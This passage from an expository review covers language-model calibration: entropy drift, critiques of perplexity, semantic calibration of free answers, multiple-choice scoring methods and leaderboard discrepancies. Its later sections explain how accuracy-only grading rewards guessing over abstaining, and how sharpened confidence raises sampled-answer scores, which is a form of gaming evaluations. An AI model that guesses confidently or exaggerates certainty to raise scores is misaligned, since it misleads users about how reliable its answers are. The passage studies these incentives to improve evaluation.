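They also prove that correcting the drift can lower the log loss. The correction raises the probability of every complete text to the same power and rescales the results to sum to one. If the model's own texts are less predictable to it than human text is, some power above one reduces the loss. This extends the argument from simple corrections, but this correction is hard to compute because the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts. A model could therefore be far from calibrated in this sense even if training had already made every easy improvement. As a practical substitute, Braverman and colleagues adjusted each candidate word according to how uncertain the model would be one step later. For an older type of network, this lowered the perplexity-scale figure for long generations by almost 20 points.

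In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) asked whether larger models would overcome the problem. They call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of its generations equals its log loss on human text. They tested base models from four families, with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human-written text, plus any prompt or problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the entropy of 5,000 such continuations per setting with the model's log loss on the human originals.

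The log loss stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a text, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising. For the articles and stories, the calibration error scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times as large had only about 11% less error. For code, the exponent was around −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size roughly halved the error. Newer model families improved somewhat faster than older ones. Larger models predict human text better, so perplexity on ordinary prose can fall a long way without much improvement in entropy calibration.

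Cao and colleagues' explanation is that a model sometimes produces something it saw only once in training, and that this unfamiliar material then throws off the following predictions. They work this out for a simplified model that learns word frequencies. If the frequency of the word at rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing a word seen only once among m training words is proportional to

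m^(1/α − 1)

In the code, α was about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the observed value. In the articles and stories, α was about 1, which gives an exponent near zero, because larger samples of prose keep turning up new rare words. The match is encouraging, but it rests on three datasets, and Cao and colleagues say they would need more to establish the relationship.

The usual ways of reducing the entropy also raise the log loss on human text. This happened both when the temperature was lowered, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, and when models were trained to follow instructions. Ordinary training does not produce both entropy calibration and a low log loss, but Cao and colleagues prove that a model can in principle have both. Their procedure starts at the last token and works backwards, adjusting the probability of each candidate token according to how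 much entropy the text after it would have. If one can train predictors of this future entropy that are accurate on new text, the adjusted model is close to entropy calibrated and its log loss is no higher than before. However, the procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, which means 50 million predictors for 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000.

### The critical-accuracy argument

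Dilution and drift are reasons to think that perplexity penalises miscalibration too lightly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) argues nearly the opposite, that perplexity penalises confidence so heavily that the more accurate of two models can have the worse perplexity.

Their argument uses a model that answers yes-or-no questions and always has the same confidence c. If its accuracy is a, its expected loss is

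L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Now consider a second model with confidence c′. To find the accuracy a′ it needs to match the first, set its loss equal to L:

−a′ ln c′ − (1 − a′) ln(1 − c′) = L

and collect the terms in a′:

a′ = (L + ln(1 − c′)) / (ln(1 − c′) − ln c′)

This is the critical accuracy. Below it, a model that is more confident than its accuracy justifies has the worse perplexity, even if it gets more questions right than the first model. Against a model whose accuracy and confidence are both 0.7, so that L is 0.611, the requirement is:

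| Confidence of the second model | Accuracy needed to match the first |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 72.0% |
| 0.90 | 77.0% |
| 0.95 | 81.0% |
| 0.99 | 86.9% |
| 0.999 | 91.2% |

A model with a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 80% therefore has a higher perplexity than the first model, 2.53 against 1.84, although it answers ten more questions per hundred correctly. Its expected loss is 0.929 nats. The critical accuracy approaches 1 as c′ does, so a completely certain model can score better than the first only if it is never wrong.

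The same formula can give a less accurate model the lower loss if the more accurate one is underconfident. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of only 0.6 has a loss of 0.551 nats. A second model with a confidence of 0.8 has the same loss at an accuracy of 76%. Veličković and colleagues call such cases an "unjustified free lunch".

They conclude that perplexity is inherently skewed and tends to favour less confident models. That is only partly right, because perplexity also penalises too little confidence, though less heavily. For an event with a 70% probability, reporting 0.5 adds 0.082 nats to the expected log loss, about half as much as reporting 0.9.

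One reply to the argument is that a proper score is meant to penalise unearned confidence. The rejected model's confidence implies one error in 100 answers, but it makes 20. Someone who double-checked only the answers with a confidence below 0.95 would check none and be wrong a fifth of the time. If the same model had a confidence of 0.8, its loss would be 0.500 nats and it would win. The table could even be read as showing that the score is lenient, since a model with 99% confidence needs to be right only 87% of the time to match one that is perfectly calibrated. Whether the ranking is a defect depends on whether users receive the probabilities or only the answers.

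The critics still have a practical point, because overconfidence can be much easier to fix than ignorance. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which adjusts a classifier's confidence using a single number fitted on held-out examples, was surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. It doesn't change the classifier's answers. An evaluator who compares raw perplexities may therefore reject a model that would have been better after a minor adjustment. Comparing the models after recalibration would be fairer, provided the examples used to recalibrate them resemble the questions they will face.

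### Long texts and unfamiliar ones

Veličković and colleagues also prove a version of the dilution problem that the reply does not answer. It concerns transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. In the transformers they consider, changing one bit of the input affects the output less as the input gets longer. If such a model confidently copies one string at every length, then at some length it must fail on a nearly identical string by reproducing the first one instead. It gets only one bit wrong, which barely raises the average loss. If the model gives the correct bit a probability of 0.001, the loss on that bit is 6.9 nats, but over 10,000 bits this adds only 0.0007 nats to the average.

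The theorem assumes that the model always outputs its most likely token and that no probability falls below some minimum. Experiments with a small transformer and with Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google, broadly matched the prediction, though the Gemma results were noisy. Veličković and colleagues note that almost nothing in this part of the argument is specific to perplexity. The share of bits copied correctly would be 99.99%, which would hide the error just as well. Only a score for the whole string, such as exact-match accuracy, would reveal it.

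Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it is later used on, is a more serious problem. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to decide whether each contained an odd or even number of ones. They saved the model every 100 steps over 5,000 steps of training and tested each version on new strings of up to 16 bits and on strings of 128 bits. On the shorter strings, the correlation between log loss and accuracy (measured by a closely related score, the micro-F1) was −0.94, so versions with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate. On the 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

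One can read the positive correlation as the score working properly. Transformers are known to have trouble extending this task to longer strings, and a model that is often wrong on them should not be confident. High perplexity on the long strings is therefore appropriate, even though it makes perplexity a poor substitute for accuracy. The experiment also uses only one, deliberately difficult task, so it cannot show how often such reversals happen in ordinary use.

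The warning appeared only on the long strings. On the familiar lengths, the model became more confident as it became more accurate, and its perplexity improved, so an evaluator who had only those strings would have seen no problem. The model kept the same confidence on the long strings, where its accuracy did not justify it. Temperature scaling fitted to the short strings would have had no information to correct this.

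## From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

Asked for the capital of France, a language model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These replies mean the same thing, but each is a different string with its own probability. Suppose a model gives them 0.35, 0.25 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 goes to replies that name Lyon. The model's confidence in Paris is 0.8, the total for the three replies, even though no single reply exceeds 0.35. The first token may give little information about the answer, because a reply that begins with "The" could still name either city.

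A model whose next-token probabilities were all exactly right would also give every answer the right probability. Real models are at best roughly calibrated across all the tokens they predict, which guarantees much less about their answers. Suppose that when a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.7, half the cases are matters of grammar, where the token is right 80% of the time, and half are matters of fact, where it is right 60% of the time. The token is right 70% of the time overall, so the model looks perfectly calibrated at 0.7, although it is overconfident about the facts.

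### Answers that are a single letter

In a multiple-choice test with lettered options, a whole answer can be a single token, so the token's probability is the answer's probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used this format in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* to test base models from the AI company Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. For example, they asked the models who the first president of the United States was, listed George Washington as option B and two other people as A and C, and ended the prompt where the answer should begin.

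Kadavath and colleagues tested models on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and on four other benchmarks. The largest models were well calibrated, even on logic questions that were difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, they found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, so good calibration was not limited to the tasks the models did well on.

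Calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. It was worse in BIG Bench's default format, which has no letters for the options and requires the model to write out its choice in full. If a model could not see the options, Kadavath and colleagues would not expect its probabilities to be calibrated, because they would be split between equivalent answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

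Calibration also suffered when "none of the above" replaced the last option, although the answer was still a single letter. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and 20 solved examples did not fix the problem. Part of the reason may be that a model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by comparing the options, whereas "none of the above" requires it to judge each one separately. There must be another cause too, because the largest model was well calibrated, except near 0 and 1, when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false.

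The true-or-false format can also turn an open-ended answer into a single-token question. The model writes an answer, and a second prompt asks whether that answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% without examples, but reasonably calibrated with 20. This probability comes from a separate judgement about a finished answer, so it does not show whether the model gives each answer as often as it should when it answers freely.

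### Grouping answers by meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested the probabilities of free answers directly. Their main tool is a collapsing function, B, which assigns every possible reply to a question to one of a finite number of classes. If the classes are meanings, all the replies that name Paris belong to the same class. The model's probability for a class is then

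P(class k | question) = sum of p(reply | question) over all replies that B assigns to k

There are too many possible replies to add up, so they estimated this by sampling 50 replies to each question. For most mathematics problems, a simple text search extracted the final answer. For the other questions, they used another language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, to reduce each reply to a short answer and, for factual questions, to identify which answers agreed.

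Semantic confidence is the share of replies in the most common class. If 40 of the 50 replies name Paris, it is 0.8. A model is semantically calibrated if these confidences match how often the most common answers are correct. A single sampled reply would be correct less often than the most common answer. If a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.8 on questions with two candidate answers, one of them correct, the most common answer is right 80% of the time and a single reply 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

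A model calibrated at one temperature will not generally be calibrated at another, because lower temperatures make the most common answer even more common. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lamb and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, found that adjusting the temperature was an effective way to improve semantic calibration.

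### Why calibrated answers might emerge from token training

Next-token training does not explicitly use the meanings of answers. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation extends the earlier argument that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple correction. Suppose that on questions where a model's semantic confidence is 0.7, its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The correction multiplies the probability of every reply with that answer's meaning by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. As in Kalai and colleagues' argument about likely texts, the best factor makes the model's probability match the real frequency. Here it is about 0.64, which lowers the confidence to 0.6 and the loss by about 0.023 nats per question.

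Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated at the level of answers if and only if no correction of this kind lowers its expected loss, even if the correction factor can vary with the confidence. This holds for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping replies. They also prove an approximate version, in which a small calibration error corresponds to a small possible reduction in loss.

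The theorem does not show that real models are calibrated. To argue that they are, Nakkiran and colleagues adopt an assumption from Błasiok and colleagues that training has already made any easy correction. The assumption is unproved, and they need it to hold separately for each kind of question.

It remains to show that the correction is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to carry out a correction to whole replies by changing its next-token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the corrected probability of each token is proportional to the old probability multiplied by

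1 + (s − 1) g

where s is the factor for whole replies and g is the probability that the reply will end up with the most common meaning if this token comes next.

Suppose the most common answer is Paris, with a confidence of 0.7, and the model should lower this to 0.6. Then g is 1 if the reply starts with "Paris" and 0 if it starts with "Lyon". If it starts with "The", the city is still undecided, and g might be 0.7. Rescaling lowers the probability of "Paris" as the first token by a seventh, while that of "Lyon" rises by a third. The probability of "The" does not change, and the model makes the rest of the correction when it reaches the name of the city.

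To do this, the model needs to predict, before it writes anything, which answer it will probably give. It does not need to know whether that answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these predictions are available, the correction requires only a small addition to the network. They conjecture that training would then find the correction.

Kadavath and colleagues had already trained models to predict, from a question alone, how likely they were to answer it correctly. They trained the models on trivia questions, sampling 30 answers to each. The large models' predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks, such as arithmetic and programming, calibration was often poor, mostly because the predictions were too low.

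Nakkiran and colleagues combine these steps into a claim they call heuristic. A model trained with cross-entropy should be semantically calibrated on familiar kinds of question if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question. The claim covers only confidence in the most common answer, because calibrating every answer's probability would require far more corrections than a model could efficiently learn.

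### Tests of the theory

According to the theory, base models that answer immediately should give calibrated answers. The theory gives no reason to expect calibrated answers from models whose later training did not use cross-entropy, or from models that reason in writing before they answer (chain-of-thought), because they often cannot predict their final answer when they start. Nakkiran and colleagues tested all three expectations in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including base and chat models.

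Two of their four datasets contain mathematics problems: GSM8K, at primary-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level. The others, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions, which in SimpleQA are deliberately difficult. Each prompt included five solved examples and called for a short answer, a complete sentence or, in mathematics only, written reasoning followed by an answer. The calibration error is SmoothECE, a version of the expected calibration error that replaces separate bins with a moving average. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2:

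| Model and style of answer | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, written reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Chat, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Chat, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Chat, written reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

#### Base models that answer immediately

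Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four datasets when they answered immediately. Calibration was not noticeably worse for full sentences than for short answers, although the same answer can be worded in many more ways as a full sentence. This is expected if calibration depends on how well a model can predict the meaning of its reply rather than on the exact words.

Even models with a billion parameters or fewer had low calibration errors, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. So the improvement with size that Kadavath and colleagues saw on lettered multiple-choice questions did not extend to free answers. However, a low calibration error can be uninformative when a small model faces very hard questions. If its 50 replies are nearly all different and nearly all wrong, its confidence and accuracy are both close to zero, so the gap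 between them has to be small.

#### Chat models

Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. Readers should interpret the table's errors of about 0.95 for short answers with some caution. A model can have an error that large only if it is almost certain of nearly every answer and wrong about nearly all of them. Nakkiran and colleagues noticed that some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt called for a short answer. They discarded any of these replies that were too long, so the remaining replies may not be typical of the models.

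Differences in accuracy also complicate comparisons of calibration between models. A model that is always certain has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, so overconfidence produces a larger error in a weak model than in a strong one. Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that raw calibration errors are not a robust basis for comparing models, and they argue that a fair comparison must account for accuracy.

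The most informative comparison is between three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which still uses cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a third version that was also trained with direct preference optimisation. The third version was significantly miscalibrated. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without using a proper score, so the result fits the theory. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and the training data changed along with the training objective.

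The evidence does not show that reinforcement learning in particular is the cause. Direct preference optimisation is an alternative to the usual reinforcement learning from human feedback, and most public chat models have been through several kinds of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues blamed "RL instruction-tuning" in their November 2025 abstract, but they refer more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

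#### Written reasoning

Base models that were calibrated when they gave immediate answers to mathematics problems became underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common of a model's 50 final answers was almost always correct, but it often led the others by only a small margin. If 30 of the 50 answers are correct on nearly every problem, the model's confidence is 0.6, while the accuracy of its most common answer is close to 1.

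The model could lower its loss by favouring its most common answer more strongly, but it would first need to recognise early in its working which steps lead to that answer. If it could do that, it would have little need to write out the working. Nakkiran and colleagues observe that chain-of-thought is useful because it lets a model reach an answer it could not have given straight away, and that this is also why it disrupts their mechanism. Chat models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, so the theory explains why calibration can fail but does not predict whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident.

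#### Predicting the model's own answers

The tests so far compare broad types of model and answer. Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition behind the theory, that a model can easily learn to predict its own answers. They added a small set of trainable parameters to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained them to produce the model's final answer to a GSM8K problem directly from the question. For the chain-of-thought prompts, this meant skipping the reasoning. They then measured the divergence between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

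The models that learned to predict their own answers well were also well calibrated. This result comes from 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset, and most of those with a large divergence used chain-of-thought. The correlation therefore largely reflects the difference between immediate answers and written reasoning. The exception was the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, which had trouble predicting its own full-sentence answers and was badly calibrated on them.

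#### The role of validation loss

Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest why base models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text closely and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often keep training to improve accuracy, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test this explanation. It concerns the loss that developers monitor during training, and they can keep monitoring it even if they publish only accuracy scores.

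All these results are for confidence measured by repeated sampling, which takes a lot of compute at 50 replies per question. Nakkiran and colleagues did not examine verbalised confidence.

### Calibration to text and calibration to truth

Cross-entropy compares a model's probabilities with what people wrote, whether or not it was true. Suppose 80% of the texts that answer a question repeat a popular myth and 20% give the correct answer. A model then minimizes its expected loss by giving the myth a probability of 0.8. Reversing the two probabilities would raise its expected loss by 0.83 nats. Over many such questions, a model that matched the text's probabilities perfectly would have a semantic confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of zero.

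This conflict rarely arises for most trivia and mathematics questions, because most texts agree with the answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues require the test questions and their reference answers to resemble the training data, and they say that TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, does not meet this condition. Miscalibration on TruthfulQA would therefore be consistent with their theory, but they did not test models on it.

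Kadavath and colleagues did include it, and their large models were well calibrated on it when the prompt included the lettered options. The format may have helped, because a base model predicts how a particular kind of document continues, and a list of lettered options probably looks more like an exam, where the marked answers are usually correct, than like a casual conversation. The result shows that a model calibrated to text can also be calibrated to the truth, even on questions that people often answer with myths, but not that this would hold for free answers or in other kinds of document.

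Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". They are particularly interested in future systems whose knowledge contradicts or goes beyond what people know, because a model could not have learned such things by imitating human writing. Ordinary benchmarks would not easily reveal the difference, since people also write the answer keys. If a key contains the same mistake as most of the training text, a model that confidently repeats the mistake will look well calibrated.

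## What accuracy rewards

To measure accuracy, an evaluator has to turn a model's probabilities into an answer, and the method determines whether honest probabilities improve the score. If the evaluator takes the option with the highest probability, calibration does not affect accuracy. If the model samples its answer from its own distribution, overconfidence can raise the expected score. If the model may decline to answer, guessing never scores lower than declining.

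### Taking the most probable option

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test with three options per question, describes the usual procedure for likelihood-ranked multiple choice. Instead of having the model write an answer, the evaluator appends each option to the question in turn and adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to the option's tokens. The option with the highest total, often after an adjustment for length, counts as the model's answer.

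Suppose a question has two options, and the first is right for 70% of the questions that look like this one to the model. If the model gives the first option a probability of 0.51, 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99, it chooses that option and its expected score is 70%. At 0.49, it chooses the second option and its expected score is 30%. Gneiting and Raftery call this scoring rule the zero-one score and list it as proper but not strictly proper, because the honest report of 0.7 gets the highest expected score, but so does any other report that favours the first option.

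The tangent picture used earlier for the log score also shows why the zero-one score does not penalize exaggeration. An honest forecaster's expected score is the larger of q and 1 − q, which forms a V when plotted against q. The right arm of the V is straight, so its tangents at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 are the same line. In Schervish's terms, the zero-one score puts all its weight on the threshold at one half.

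Accuracy is a proper score, although critics sometimes call it improper. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) correct this claim, which they had found on blogs, in *Properization*, but they agree that accuracy has serious limitations as a measure of performance. An improper score would push models away from honest probabilities, whereas likelihood-ranked accuracy doesn't push them in any direction. If a developer squared the probabilities on a two-option question and rescaled them to sum to 1, 0.7 would become about 0.84 and the accuracy would stay the same. Temperature scaling might repair the damage, but it wouldn't improve accuracy. This insensitivity does harm only if something else in training makes the model overconfident, as happened with Guo and colleagues' image classifier.

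### Letters, full answers and length

Evaluators can score either letters or whole answers. In the lettered format, which Kadavath and colleagues used, the prompt labels each option with a letter, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of those letters. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full answers as continuations. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) also describes a hybrid that lists the options without letters and scores their full text. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), the cloze format takes a lot of computation and usually needs normalisation to work well, whereas the lettered format needs no normalisation.

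Normalisation adjusts the total log probability, which otherwise favours short answers. Here is an invented example for the question "What do bees collect from flowers?", with log probabilities in nats:

| Option | Characters | Log probability | Log probability per character | Log probability without the question | Gain from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 5 | −4.0 | −0.80 | −7.0 | 3.0 |
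| Nectar and pollen | 17 | −5.1 | −0.30 | −16.1 | 11.0 |
| Small stones | 12 | −15.0 | −1.25 | −17.0 | 2.0 |

"Water" has the highest raw total. The model may have learned the right answer but spread its probability over other wordings, such as "Nectar" and "Pollen", that are not among the options. "Nectar and pollen" scores highest if the total is divided by the number of characters. It also scores highest if we subtract the log probability that the answer has without the question, a method that Biderman and colleagues call mutual information and describe as nonstandard. Their software can also divide by the length in bytes. Dividing by the number of tokens is another option, but the result depends on the tokeniser.

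*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, prescribes dividing by the number of characters for five benchmarks in the cloze format. It prescribes no normalisation for BoolQ, where the only answers are the single tokens "yes" and "no". The prescribed method generally scored very close to the highest-scoring method for each task and model.

Length normalisation makes the score improper for probabilities of whole replies. Suppose a model can give only two replies, "Yes" and "Not in most countries", and their true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the model assigns those probabilities, the log probability per character is −0.17 for the short reply and −0.04 for the long one. The evaluator therefore selects the long reply, which is right 40% of the time. If the model instead assigned "Yes" a probability of 0.95, the evaluator would select "Yes", which is right 60% of the time. This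 objection is less serious than it sounds, because the probability of one exact wording is seldom a good estimate of the chance that the answer is correct, and normalisation is an attempt to compensate for that.

The choice of procedure can change accuracy by more than many improvements to the models themselves. In 2023, users noticed that LLaMA, then the top model on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, scored much lower there than in its own paper. The test was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to three programs that all reported an "MMLU score". The original program compared the probabilities of the four letters. Stanford's program, part of its HELM suite of evaluations, had the model generate a letter. The leaderboard used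 the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, which at the time compared the probabilities of each letter followed by the full text of its answer. These are the results for five of the eight models that Hugging Face tested:

| Model | Compare letters (original) | Generate a letter (HELM) | Compare letters with full answers (Harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
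| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA 65B lost about 15 percentage points under the Harness, and Falcon 40B moved from third place to first. The smallest Falcon model gained almost ten points. It had scored close to 0.25, the level of random guessing, when the evaluator compared letters, so it may have been unable to use the letters at all. The prompts also differed slightly between the programs, which may explain some of the gap. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the Harness to match the original program.

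Comparing letters and generating a letter gave similar results here, but they are different tests. A model might give its highest probability to a word that is not an option, such as "Zygote" in Hugging Face's example. The original program would ignore that word and could still award the point if the correct letter ranked above the other three, while HELM would mark the answer wrong. Solved examples in the prompt make such answers less likely, which is one reason evaluators usually include five examples for MMLU.

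The choice still matters for more recent models. Qian and colleagues used two plausible evaluations to rank six Norwegian models, which each had 2 billion parameters and differed only in their training text. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6. The evaluations differed in five settings, including the format, the normalisation and the metric, so the reversal cannot be attributed to any one of them. Across their larger set of tests, the cloze format worked better for small models, while the lettered format became more competitive as models grew.

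### Drawing an answer at random

Evaluators mostly use likelihood ranking for base models. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, uses it for models not trained to follow instructions and has all other models write out an answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* also scored commercial models on generated text, because their probabilities were not available.

When a model writes its answer by sampling at a temperature of 1, it gives each answer as often as its probabilities imply. Write qᵢ for the true probability that answer i is correct and pᵢ for the model's probability of giving it. The expected accuracy is then

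expected accuracy = Σ qᵢ pᵢ

When a model's answers are sampled, its expected accuracy is a linear score, which rewards exaggerated confidence. With two possible answers and a true probability of 0.7 for the likelier one, a model that samples from the true probabilities is right 58% of the time, while a model that gives the likelier answer a probability of 0.99 is right 69.6% of the time. Each additional percentage point of confidence in that answer adds 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, up to certainty.

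The same holds with more answers. If four answers have true probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a model that gives each answer with its true probability is right 30% of the time, whereas a model that always gives the first answer is right 40% of the time. Expected accuracy is a weighted average of the true probabilities qᵢ, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so the best strategy is to put all the probability on the likeliest answer. Sharpening in this way gives the highest accuracy only if the model's top answer really is the likeliest. A model that always gave the answer with a true probability of 0.1 would be right only 10% of the time.

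Some evaluators use the linear score on purpose. Qian and colleagues include the average probability of the correct option among their metrics because accuracy can hide gradual progress. If a model's probability for the correct option rises from 0.1 to 0.3 during training, its accuracy improves only if that option overtakes the others. They found this kind of metric more informative than accuracy for small models. But using it to choose training data can favour data that make a model overconfident, even if its most probable answers stay the same.

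### Greedy decoding and majority voting

Evaluators can use greedy decoding to remove most of the reward for overconfidence without changing the model. Greedy decoding always outputs the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. If the answer is a single token, such as a letter, the output is always the model's most probable answer, so a calibrated model that gives its top answers a probability of 0.7 scores the full 70%.

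Brehmer and Gneiting show how to repair an improper score by replacing each forecast with the report that would have the best expected score if the forecast were true. For the linear score on a yes-or-no event, that report is certainty in the more likely outcome, and the repaired score is the zero-one score. Greedy decoding makes this replacement when the model answers, so distorting the model's probabilities beforehand is unnecessary.

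For longer answers, the most probable first token may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.4, "Paris" 0.3 and "It's Paris" 0.3. Greedy decoding begins with "Lyon", although the two Paris answers total 0.6. If the totals for each city are calibrated, the greedy answer is right 40% of the time, while a single random sample would be right 52% of the time. The model could improve its greedy score by always wording the Paris answer the same way, without changing its confidence in either city.

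Majority voting avoids the problem with wording, provided the evaluator can tell which replies agree. The model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer counts. These are the expected accuracies for the two-answer question with a true probability of 0.7:

| Model's probability for the likelier answer | One sample | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Most probable answer |
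|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 58.0% | 63.5% | 69.3% | 70.0% |
| 0.9 | 66.0% | 69.7% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.99 | 69.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

With one sample, moving from 0.7 to 0.99 gains 11.6 percentage points. With 25 votes, the same move gains only 0.7 points, but the evaluation requires 25 times as many answers. Voting combines the answers before grading them. Many evaluators instead grade each sample separately and report the average, as Qian and colleagues did for their tests of generated text. Averaging makes the result less noisy but doesn't change the expected score, so the reward for sharpening is the same as with one sample.

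Scoring written answers for accuracy favours overconfidence only under some decoding settings. A developer can raise the score of one sampled answer by lowering the temperature, which leaves the model's underlying probabilities unchanged, or by training the model to be more certain, which damages the probabilities an evaluator would measure at a temperature of 1.

### Guessing and abstaining

When a model can answer "I don't know", right-or-wrong grading usually gives that reply zero points, the same as a mistake. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

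Let P(r) be the probability, given everything the model knows, that the grader will accept response r. A correct response earns one point and anything else earns zero, so the expected score of r is simply P(r). This cannot be negative, and abstaining earns exactly zero, so a guess is never worse. To show that some guess is strictly better, suppose there are n possible answers and the grader accepts at least one of them. The probabilities of acceptance must then add up to at least one:

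P(r₁) + P(r₂) + … + P(rₙ) ≥ 1

If exactly one of n possible answers is correct and earns a point, the most likely answer has an expected score of at least 1/n, which is above zero. If someone asks for a stranger's birthday, for example, a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

The proof assumes that the grader would accept some answer and that abstaining never earns credit. A few benchmarks deliberately break the second condition. BBQ, a test for social bias, includes questions that don't give enough information to single out a person, and for these questions the answer key lists "I don't know" as correct. Penalties for wrong answers also change the result, because guessing can then lower the expected score.

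Kalai and colleagues' earlier preprint illustrates the consequence with two imaginary models that have the same knowledge. Model A abstains whenever it is unsure and never states a falsehood, while Model B always guesses. Model B will have the higher accuracy because some of its guesses will be right.

Two real models from OpenAI came close to this pattern on SimpleQA, the collection of difficult factual questions:

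| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but its error rate was 56 points higher. When GPT-5-mini did answer, it was right about 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. The models may differ in knowledge as well as in willingness to guess, but the comparison still shows how little of the difference in errors appears in the accuracy figures. Kalai and colleagues note that developers often use accuracy as the headline result for SimpleQA, although the test's creators did not intend this.

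### Ten popular benchmarks

To find out how common this kind of grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, combined existing tests, with three in common. The other two were the leaderboards of single benchmarks, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. That made ten benchmarks in total:

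| Benchmark | Material | Grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder successor to MMLU | Multiple choice | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 tasks from BIG Bench | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Equivalence to the reference answer | None |
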